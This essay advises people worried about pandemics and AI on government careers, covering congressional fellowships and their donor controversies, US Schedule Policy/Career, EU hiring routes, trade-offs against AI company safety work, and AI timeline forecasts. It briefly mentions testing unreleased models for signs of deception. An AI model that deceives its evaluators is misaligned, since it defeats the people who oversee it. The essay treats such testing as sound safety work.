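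TechCongress takes eight to ten weeks to choose its fellows, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Applicants submit two essays, a policy memo and a CV without their name on it. Staff review these anonymously, then hold a 20-minute interview and a 45-minute one. Applicants must be US citizens or immigrants brought to the country as children who qualify for protection from deportation. They also need at least two years' experience or a recent graduate degree. Fellows spend three weeks learning about Congress and technology policy, and three weeks finding a congressional office to work in. TechCongress pays an early-career stipend through its *Congressional Innovation Fellowship* and a higher one through its *Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

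TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 fellows of 2026. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Elizabeth Merrigan covers AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, and Alexander Koch works on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Others deal with data privacy, energy or consumer protection, but no listed portfolio mentions pandemics or nuclear weapons. A technologist who wants to work on catastrophic risks therefore needs to choose the office carefully. TechCongress tells fellows not to expect to pass a law, which it says is rare in such a short time.

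The results look impressive but are hard to interpret. Horizon's "over 90 per cent" includes policy jobs outside government, and Horizon does not say how many alumni would have found such jobs without the fellowship. In the study by Linos and colleagues, 57 per cent of rejected finalists did so. If the same were true of Horizon's alumni, the fellowship would have changed the careers of about a third of them, though this is only an illustration because the study covered neither programme. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, praised Horizon's placements but thought it too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

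TechCongress' figures depend on definitions too. In a job-board notice, TechCongress says that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, which is consistent with the split into thirds only if think tanks and charities count as the public sector. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) is more precise, reporting that 35 of the first 130 fellows, or 27 per cent, became full-time congressional staff.

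### Donors with views on AI

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long considered advanced AI a threat to human survival, and is also a major funder of 80,000 Hours. Horizon fellows were working for three senators leading the Senate's discussions on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of a senator who wanted to require AI companies to have licences.

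Politico quoted several critics. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, feared that attention to extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the largest companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

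Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had not helped to select, train or place the fellows. It denied that money was the motive, and argued that safety rules would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his investment in Anthropic. Spokespeople for some of the senators said the senators made their own decisions and that senior staff supervised the fellows.

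Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold a particular worldview. So Horizon may not have screened for beliefs, but its founding donor did hope to attract people with certain interests. Such a programme can influence policy just by choosing which kinds of expert to pay for.

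Politico had found several of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website, so Fortune (2023) went too far when it retold the story and called the influence covert. Horizon's funding was harder to trace, because Zwetsloot would not say how much still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Good Ventures, another foundation funded by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

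Two years later the complaint had shifted from licensing to export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then proposed a law giving American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Horizon said that host offices decided what fellows worked on, and that its fellows and donors held a wide range of political views. By then it had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls, and some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

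The arrangement is legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people working in federal agencies and Congress. TechCongress fellows must follow the ethics rules for congressional staff, including limits on gifts and outside payments. They also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, which must account for past and future jobs and their partner's finances. These rules mainly address private gain, so a donor who wants stricter AI laws but makes no money from them can still pay the person who advises a senator on those laws.

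Neither article showed that a fellow had changed a bill in a donor's favour. But fellows are hired to help shape bills, and influence on a draft seldom leaves public evidence, so the lack of proof is only weakly reassuring. Fellows also meet a need in Congress, which even some critics of the network agree has too few staff who understand technology. Without fellows, members would rely more on company lobbyists.

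Spreading the funding more widely would help, because a fellow is freer to disagree with a donor who pays a fifth of the costs than with one who pays most of them. TechCongress accepts no corporate money and says that no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget. The Packard Foundation granted it $450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026 (*TechCongress Foundation*). It can still take money from individuals who became rich through technology, and InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits, lists the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among its first funders.

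### Weaker protection for career staff

After a probationary period, most career federal employees are entitled to notice before dismissal and can appeal it to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. A 1978 law exempts posts with a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". Presidents had generally applied that exemption to political appointees, but in October 2020 President Trump extended it to some career staff under the name Schedule F. President Biden cancelled the order a few months later, and Trump revived it as Schedule Policy/Career on his first day back in office in January 2025.

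The Office of Personnel Management issued its final rule on Schedule Policy/Career in February 2026. Staff whose posts move to the new schedule lose their right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). The president decides which posts to move. In June he signed an order covering about 8,000 posts, and agencies had a week to reclassify them (Wagner, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, 2026).

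The administration argues that people who shape policy should answer to the elected president for their results. OPM says the old procedures made dismissal for poor performance or misconduct extremely rare. Agencies must still hire on merit for these posts, and the rule forbids loyalty tests, political discrimination and its use for mass layoffs. This argument has some merit, because if officials differ in ability as much as the research on Russian purchasing officers and World Bank managers suggests, keeping a poor one in an important job for decades is harmful.

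Critics reply that staff must rely for protection on the same agencies that might retaliate against them. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates retaliation against most career staff, but for these posts the employing agency now enforces the ban on retaliation. An official who believed that her department had punished her for warning about a weak pandemic plan would have to complain to that department. The category is also vague. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's interpretation can cover people who merely view or circulate unpublished policy proposals, and that the February rule does not define the key terms.

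The National Treasury Employees Union first sued over the policy in 2020 and dropped the case when Biden cancelled the order. It sued again in January 2025. A court in Washington paused that case, then agreed in March 2026 that the union could file a new complaint within 14 days of an order placing particular posts in the schedule. The June order did this. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and four unions brought another case in Maryland.

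The unions face a difficult legal problem, partly because Congress has given the president wide powers over the civil service. In an earlier case, *NTEU v. Horner*, a court rejected a reclassification because the agency responsible, OPM, had not justified it. But the law that lets judges strike down poorly reasoned agency decisions does not cover the president, which may be why the rule leaves the choice of posts to him.

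In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected a different argument, that the president's constitutional powers override the civil service law when he dismisses staff (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*). The ruling helps officials who still have the ordinary protections, but it does less for the 8,000, because their reclassification relies on an exemption in the law itself.

Under the administration's hiring plan, many adverts also asked candidates how they would help to advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Unions called the question a loyalty test, while the administration said it let candidates show their dedication to public service and that nobody formally scored the answers. On 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole ordered the government to stop using the question while the case continued, finding that the unions would probably win on free speech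 grounds. He did not stop agencies from considering answers they had already collected. Four days after the order, at least 38 adverts still included the question, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Defies Judge Over ‘Loyalty’ Test for New Goons*.

### Planning an American career

The 8,000 posts are about 0.4 per cent of roughly two million federal civilian jobs, but they are concentrated among people who shape policy. The number could grow, since OPM estimated in 2025 that about 50,000 posts might qualify. Someone who wants to influence a national pandemic strategy is much more likely to be affected than someone who runs a laboratory.

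The rules may also change again, since one president has already cancelled the schedule that another created. An official who joins at 25 and retires at 60 will probably serve under at least five presidents. Congress could settle the rules by law, and members have introduced a bill that would limit reclassification.

Nobody has yet measured whether officials without appeal rights give more timid advice. Some probably will, especially those with a mortgage or skills that only the government hires for. An official may have to choose between an influential post with little protection and a safer one with less influence.

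OPM's *Schedule Policy/Career* includes template notices for applicants, so candidates can check a post's status before accepting it. Staff in the new schedule gain "competitive status" after two years of continuous service, which makes it easier to move to an ordinary career post. Dismissal is also less frightening for people with skills that employers outside government want, such as epidemiology or machine learning.

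### Joining the European Union's institutions

The European Commission has about 32,000 staff, and more than half are permanent officials. They enter through competitions run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO). Candidates need a good command of at least two EU languages and EU citizenship, so British applicants have needed a passport from an EU country since Brexit. Graduate policy jobs also require a degree of at least three years, but no work experience.

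General graduate competitions are rare. In 2019 more than 20,000 people competed for about 150 places, a success rate below 1 per cent. EPSO did not open another until February 2026, when it offered nearly 1,500 places. Seven years of graduates had been waiting by then, so the success rate did not rise in proportion to the number of places. Separate competitions for specialists, such as lawyers, economists or technical experts, usually require experience.

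EPSO now uses online tests. Those for the graduate competition cover reasoning, knowledge of the EU and digital skills, and include a written exercise. Candidates who pass join a reserve list, from which departments choose people to interview. This can take months or longer, and some candidates never get an offer. A new graduate official earns a basic salary of about €6,000 a month and pays EU tax on it instead of national income tax.

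Permanent EU officials are harder to dismiss than the American staff in the new schedule. After a nine-month probation, they can lose their jobs only through set procedures, for example for misconduct or incompetence, and they can appeal to the EU's courts. The Commission's president cannot change this alone, because the staff rules are a law that can be changed only with the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments.

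Contract posts are a quicker way in. Candidates register in a permanently open EPSO database, and departments with vacancies search it, arrange a test and interview the best candidates. Graduates in the highest of the four contract groups start on a little over €4,000 a month. They can normally work for the Commission for at most six years, though some EU agencies, including the disease control centre in Stockholm, can offer indefinite contracts. The AI Office advertised its first technical jobs in 2024 as contract posts, so machine learning specialists could apply without waiting for a competition.

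Many people begin with a traineeship. The Commission's Blue Book scheme takes about 1,000 graduates each March and October for five months. It pays roughly €1,500 a month and usually has well over ten applicants for each place. It accepts a limited number of people from outside the EU. Trainees have no right to a job afterwards, but they learn which teams are hiring and can register for contract work. The European Parliament has its own traineeships, and its members choose their own assistants, much as members of Congress do.

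Officials in national governments can work at the European Commission in Brussels on secondment for up to four years, or six in exceptional cases. Their own employer has to agree and continues to pay their salary, while the Commission adds a daily allowance. They usually need at least three years' experience. Secondment suits someone in a national health ministry who wants to work on European vaccine purchasing and then return.

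Secondment also creates a conflict of interest, since a seconded official works on EU policy while a member state pays the salary. The Commission requires these officials to act only in the EU's interest and limits their authority to represent it on their own. But an official who expects to return to, say, the French health ministry in two years still has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

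## When is a government job the better choice?

Officials accept slow hiring, modest pay and limits on what they can say in return for a part in decisions that only governments can make. Someone worried about catastrophic risks could instead join a think tank, campaign, stand for election, work on safety at an AI company, or study how institutions could decide better. It helps to compare these careers by how close they are to the decisions, how freely people in them can speak, how soon they can have an effect and what skills they gain.

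| Work | Access to decisions | Freedom to speak | Time to first effect | Main skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil service | Drafts the options | Frank in private, little in public | Months to years | Drafting, negotiating |
| Think tank | Has to persuade officials or ministers | Wide, if funders accept it | Months | Research, writing |
| Campaigning | Applies pressure from outside | Widest | Days to years | Publicity, organising |
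| Elected politics | Highest in office, low in opposition | Wide, within party discipline | Years | Persuasion, bargaining |
| Safety work at an AI company | Direct, but only on its own models | Depends on the employer | Weeks | Technical work on the newest models |
| Research on decision methods | Indirect | Wide | Years | Experiments, statistics |

These are rough judgements about typical jobs, and a good job in a weak category can easily be better than a poor one in a strong category.

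### How the careers compare

Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal AI law, quietly promoted by Anthropic, that illustrates how access differs between jobs. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court, and the order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. A congressional aide or a Commerce Department official could try to lengthen the 45 days before a vote. A think tank could publish a better clause, campaigners could make the existing one embarrassing to support, and an Anthropic employee could object to it inside the company, but a forecasting researcher would have little to contribute.

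The best argument for working in a government is that it can bind every company in its territory at once. AI company staff do make some decisions that no official makes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he was joining the company to help design the character of its model, Claude. But staff have much less say over whether their company should build a more powerful model. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez argues that no company wants to slow down first, because it would lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

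British officials can be blunt with a minister but can't criticise a policy in public. Fast Streamers and more senior officials also have to stay out of national party politics. The limits are less clear at AI companies. OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on monitoring its models in the autumn of 2026. They said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, the researchers' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

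Campaigners can sometimes act fastest. Wiblin argues that there is often no time to wait for governments to pass laws about AI, and that public pressure on the companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He is an advocate for this kind of work, though, and nobody has counted the campaigns that failed. A company can give way to angry staff and customers within days, but it can also change its mind when they lose interest, and a law is harder to abandon.

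The civil service teaches people to write clearly, learn new subjects quickly and get agreement from people with different interests. 80,000 Hours warns that private employers often undervalue this experience, so it is easier to move from a company into government than the other way. Several officials it interviewed found the culture conformist and stifling. 80,000 Hours suggests academia or a think tank for people who are much better at research than at working with others, and party politics for people with strong social skills who are happy to commit to a party.

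Research on decision methods suits people who would enjoy running the experiments that the field still lacks. For example, most training in judging probabilities uses trivia questions, and 80,000 Hours would like researchers to test whether this training improves judgements about real events. It also recommends a government job in this field, programme manager at IARPA, the agency that funded the forecasting tournament.

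### Where legitimate advice ends

Someone who joins the civil service to reduce existential risk has an agenda, while the British Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the government's. Having a motive is not a breach of the Code, since plenty of officials join the health department because they care about health. The trouble starts when the motive changes the advice without the minister knowing. Suppose an official who cares about pandemics is working for a minister who has doubts about the mask stockpile, or has already refused it:

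| Legitimate | Not legitimate |
| --- | --- |
| Suggesting that the minister look at the subject | Keeping opposing views out of the minister's papers |
| Giving the highest credible estimate of the risk beside the others | Giving only the highest estimate |
| Offering a cheaper option after a refusal | Buying some masks anyway |
| Raising the subject again when there is new evidence | Delaying the cancellation in the hope that the minister will leave |
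| Complaining under the Code, or resigning | Leaking the submission to a newspaper |

The hardest cases come up in drafting, where no choice of options or assumptions is perfectly neutral. A useful test for officials is whether they could tell the minister the reason for each choice without embarrassment. An official who thinks foreigners and future generations count as much as current residents can describe the effects on them in a separate paragraph, but slipping those effects into the benefit-cost ratio would break the Treasury's rules and mislead the minister.

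Officials may also have to help carry out a policy they think is dangerous, such as closing a pandemic team. 80,000 Hours suggests that officials try to make such policies less bad and avoid jobs in areas whose aims they reject. Trying to make a policy less bad is legitimate only within the limits of the minister's decision. An official could propose saving the team's exercise reports and giving its most urgent tasks to someone else, but should not quietly keep the team going under another name.

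Some people will find this neutrality intolerable and would do better in campaigning or politics. But it also gives officials some of their influence, since a new minister from another party will listen to them only if they seem willing to serve any government. Officials who secretly coordinated to promote one cause would lose that trust, and would probably lose it for honest colleagues who share their concerns. Employees elsewhere aren't free to follow their own views either. AI company staff, for example, have to carry out their managers' decisions and have nothing like the Civil Service Commission to hear their complaints.

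### Better decisions for bad aims

If officials make a government better at reaching its goals, they also make it better at reaching bad ones. The researcher Lizka Vaintrob distinguishes two kinds of work on institutional decisions. Value-neutral work improves how well institutions decide without considering their aims, for example by developing forecasting tools that anyone can use. Value-oriented work either tries to improve an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good. She sketches the relationship roughly like this:

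benefit = how far the aims serve the public good × quality of decisions × other factors, such as power

The first term can be negative. Suppose a helpful agency scores 0.5 for its aims and a harmful one scores −0.5, and a new forecasting method raises the quality of both agencies' decisions from 0.4 to 0.6. The helpful agency's benefit and the harmful agency's damage both rise from 0.2 to 0.3. If the harmful agency has more power, the method does more harm than good.

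Vaintrob accepts that most institutions may have fairly good aims, and that companies often raise economic growth while pursuing profit. But she worries that a few very harmful activities, such as factory farming and research that makes viruses more dangerous, could outweigh the rest. She also doubts that better reasoning makes an institution's aims any kinder, or that well-meaning institutions adopt new methods sooner. One of the people behind the Effective Institutions Project disagreed on the last point, arguing that even public tools spread through professional networks, so well-intentioned groups could get most of the benefit. He thought this was happening with the forecasting site Metaculus. Neither had measured who uses such tools.

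The Effective Institutions Project's broader answer is to choose the institution carefully. For existential risk, its method for comparing institutions comes down to something like this:

potential gain = risk the institution can influence × improvement from reform × (1 − share other reformers would achieve anyway)

Suppose there is a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe this century and an agency could influence a tenth of that risk. If reform would improve the agency's handling of it by 5 per cent, and other reformers would achieve half of that improvement anyway, the potential reduction in risk is 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. These numbers are guesses, so the method is better for comparing agencies than for valuing any one of them. For a specific reform, the project's method also includes estimating the chance that the reform would help an institution serve its own people at everyone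 else's expense.

Officials can choose where to work, but they have no right to change a government's aims by stealth. Changing those aims is a job for politicians, campaigners and voters. But an official can join a team that detects outbreaks instead of one that promotes risky research, and then improve that team's reasoning as much as possible.

### One risk or better government in general?

If someone considers one problem much more urgent than others and has a chance to work on it directly, 80,000 Hours thinks it is "likely more effective to do the direct work" than to reform how governments make decisions. If that problem is pandemics, for example, a forecasting platform for the whole civil service would mostly improve decisions about pensions, roads and schools, while a team that finds new viruses sooner would spend all its time on pandemics.

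80,000 Hours makes an exception for problems that nobody can solve without better decision-making. Britain's pandemic planning before 2020 looks like such a case, since weak incentives held it back more than ignorance did. But even there, the most useful reform would have been specific to pandemic planning. An official in the Cabinet Office's Resilience Directorate who improves how Britain writes its disaster scenarios is both improving government decision-making and working on catastrophic risk, so the post is worth considering for people interested in either.

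### Is fifteen years too slow?

80,000 Hours estimated before 2020 that people on a graduate scheme took about 4 years to reach Grade 7 and about 15 to enter the Senior Civil Service. At that pace, a graduate who starts in September 2027 would reach Grade 7 in about 2031 and enter the Senior Civil Service as a deputy director in about 2042.

The most important decisions about AI may come much sooner. The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would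 beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was speeding up the research.

If they are right, a new Fast Streamer will still be in a first posting when it happens. The skills that official hopes to build over 15 years may also lose much of their value, though the same is true of skills in research and most other office work. The legal authority to approve or forbid something may keep its value longer than the ability to write a good briefing.

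There are several reasons not to give up on government, starting with the chance that the forecasts are wrong. The group's own estimates have moved a lot:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75 per cent.
- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
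- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their forecasts had hardly changed.

The sharp change in November came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had assigned less than a 4 per cent chance to as much AI-driven acceleration as they now infer from METR's estimate. Their model could be wrong again, in either direction.

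Others read the November evidence differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He says a plan is bad if it assumes more time, or if it would fail should events take longer and has no fallback. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about different companies. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a reason not to rely on the later dates.

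Specialists can also skip many of the early promotions. An engineer who joins at Grade 7 in 2027 already has the grade the graduate reaches in 2031, and the AI Security Institute can hire technical staff more quickly than most of government. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which governments would have to negotiate and enforce. Short timelines therefore make experienced officials and specialists who can start quickly more valuable, and long apprenticeships less so.

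At the official estimate of 3 per cent a year, the chance of an influenza pandemic within 15 years is 37 per cent, so the graduate would probably reach the senior grades before the next one. This argument is weaker if very powerful AI arrives early, because it could change pandemic policy by making engineered viruses easier to produce or vaccines faster to develop.

### Bengio's appeal to AI company staff

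On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that each company has to build the most powerful AI before a less responsible rival does. In a November interview for CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he said again that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider their work.

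Bengio doubted that governments would regulate AI in time. He invited people to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, not to become officials. He was partly recruiting for his own organisation, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million, but that does not make his argument wrong.

Bengio conceded the main argument for staying, that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, published before the letter, makes the case in more detail. Some roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it, and safety researchers inside may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI. He later told an audience at Stanford University, "I'm not sure I made the right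 decision in leaving," and said he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* objects that the leading companies spend most of their resources on making AI more capable, not on controlling it. It also doubts that safety-minded employees can sound the alarm at a critical moment. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, give that doubt some support. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson as saying that the companies were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety culture is better but still inadequate.

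Both sides can be right about different jobs. Someone who tests an unreleased model for signs of deception may find no equivalent work outside the company, and leaving would do little good if someone less careful took over. Bengio's appeal is much more persuasive for people whose work mainly makes models more powerful, whatever they hope to do later.

People who leave AI companies can still speak up about safety. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he was moving to METR, saying that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Governments need such people too. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues that safety work must continue after a model is built, because the danger also depends on where people use it. An engineer who knows how models fail could be valuable in a health service or a power network,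 and a former company researcher at the AI Security Institute would know which questions a developer might prefer not to answer.

### A new graduate

Suppose a 22-year-old British biology graduate with no specialist experience is worried about both pandemics and AI. The civil service is a good first choice for working on pandemics. The work needs people who stay in the field, and by about 2031 the graduate could be drafting submissions on vaccines or outbreak detection. The Fast Stream is hard to enter, so the graduate should also apply for individual posts at the UK Health Security Agency and the health department, and for research jobs at think tanks.

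If the graduate thinks AI matters far more than pandemics and expects the main decisions before 2029, a junior post in a large department is a poor choice. The graduate could be working on AI policy within months at a small think tank, on a campaign or in an MP's office. If the graduate is unsure, the civil service leaves more options open within policy. But someone who may later want a career in business should probably start in business, because moving into government later is easier than moving out.

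Temperament could matter more than either forecast. A graduate would be unhappy in the civil service if they could not defend a minister's decision after losing the argument, or in a campaign if they dislike public conflict. They can easily find out whether government would suit them by doing an internship and asking several officials about a policy that they thought was wrong but had to carry out.

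### A mid-career engineer

Now suppose a 38-year-old machine learning engineer earns £120,000 at a British technology company and is mainly worried about AI. The AI Security Institute is an obvious place to apply, since it can match that salary for technical staff and the work does not require years of promotion first. The engineer would also make more difference there because their expertise is scarce.

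A safety post at an AI company would be better if the engineer's research needs access to a model's inner workings or a lot of computing power. Before accepting, the engineer should ask who can stop a release, whether the team can publish results that embarrass the company, and how often staff move from safety to other work. Vague answers would be a good reason to prefer the institute or an independent evaluator such as METR. The engineer should also consider the effect of owning shares in the company. Coxon admitted that his remaining OpenAI shares made it harder to argue for AI safety, but kept them because he liked the money.

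If the engineer wants to argue publicly for a pause in AI development, a campaign or think tank would make better use of their expertise, and neither the institute nor a company would be suitable. If their family can't manage on an uncertain income, a permanent government post may be better than a short contract, even if it starts later. And if their experience is in hospital software rather than machine learning, the best offer could come from the UK Health Security Agency, where faster reporting of unusual infections would help in the next pandemic regardless of when powerful AI arrives.
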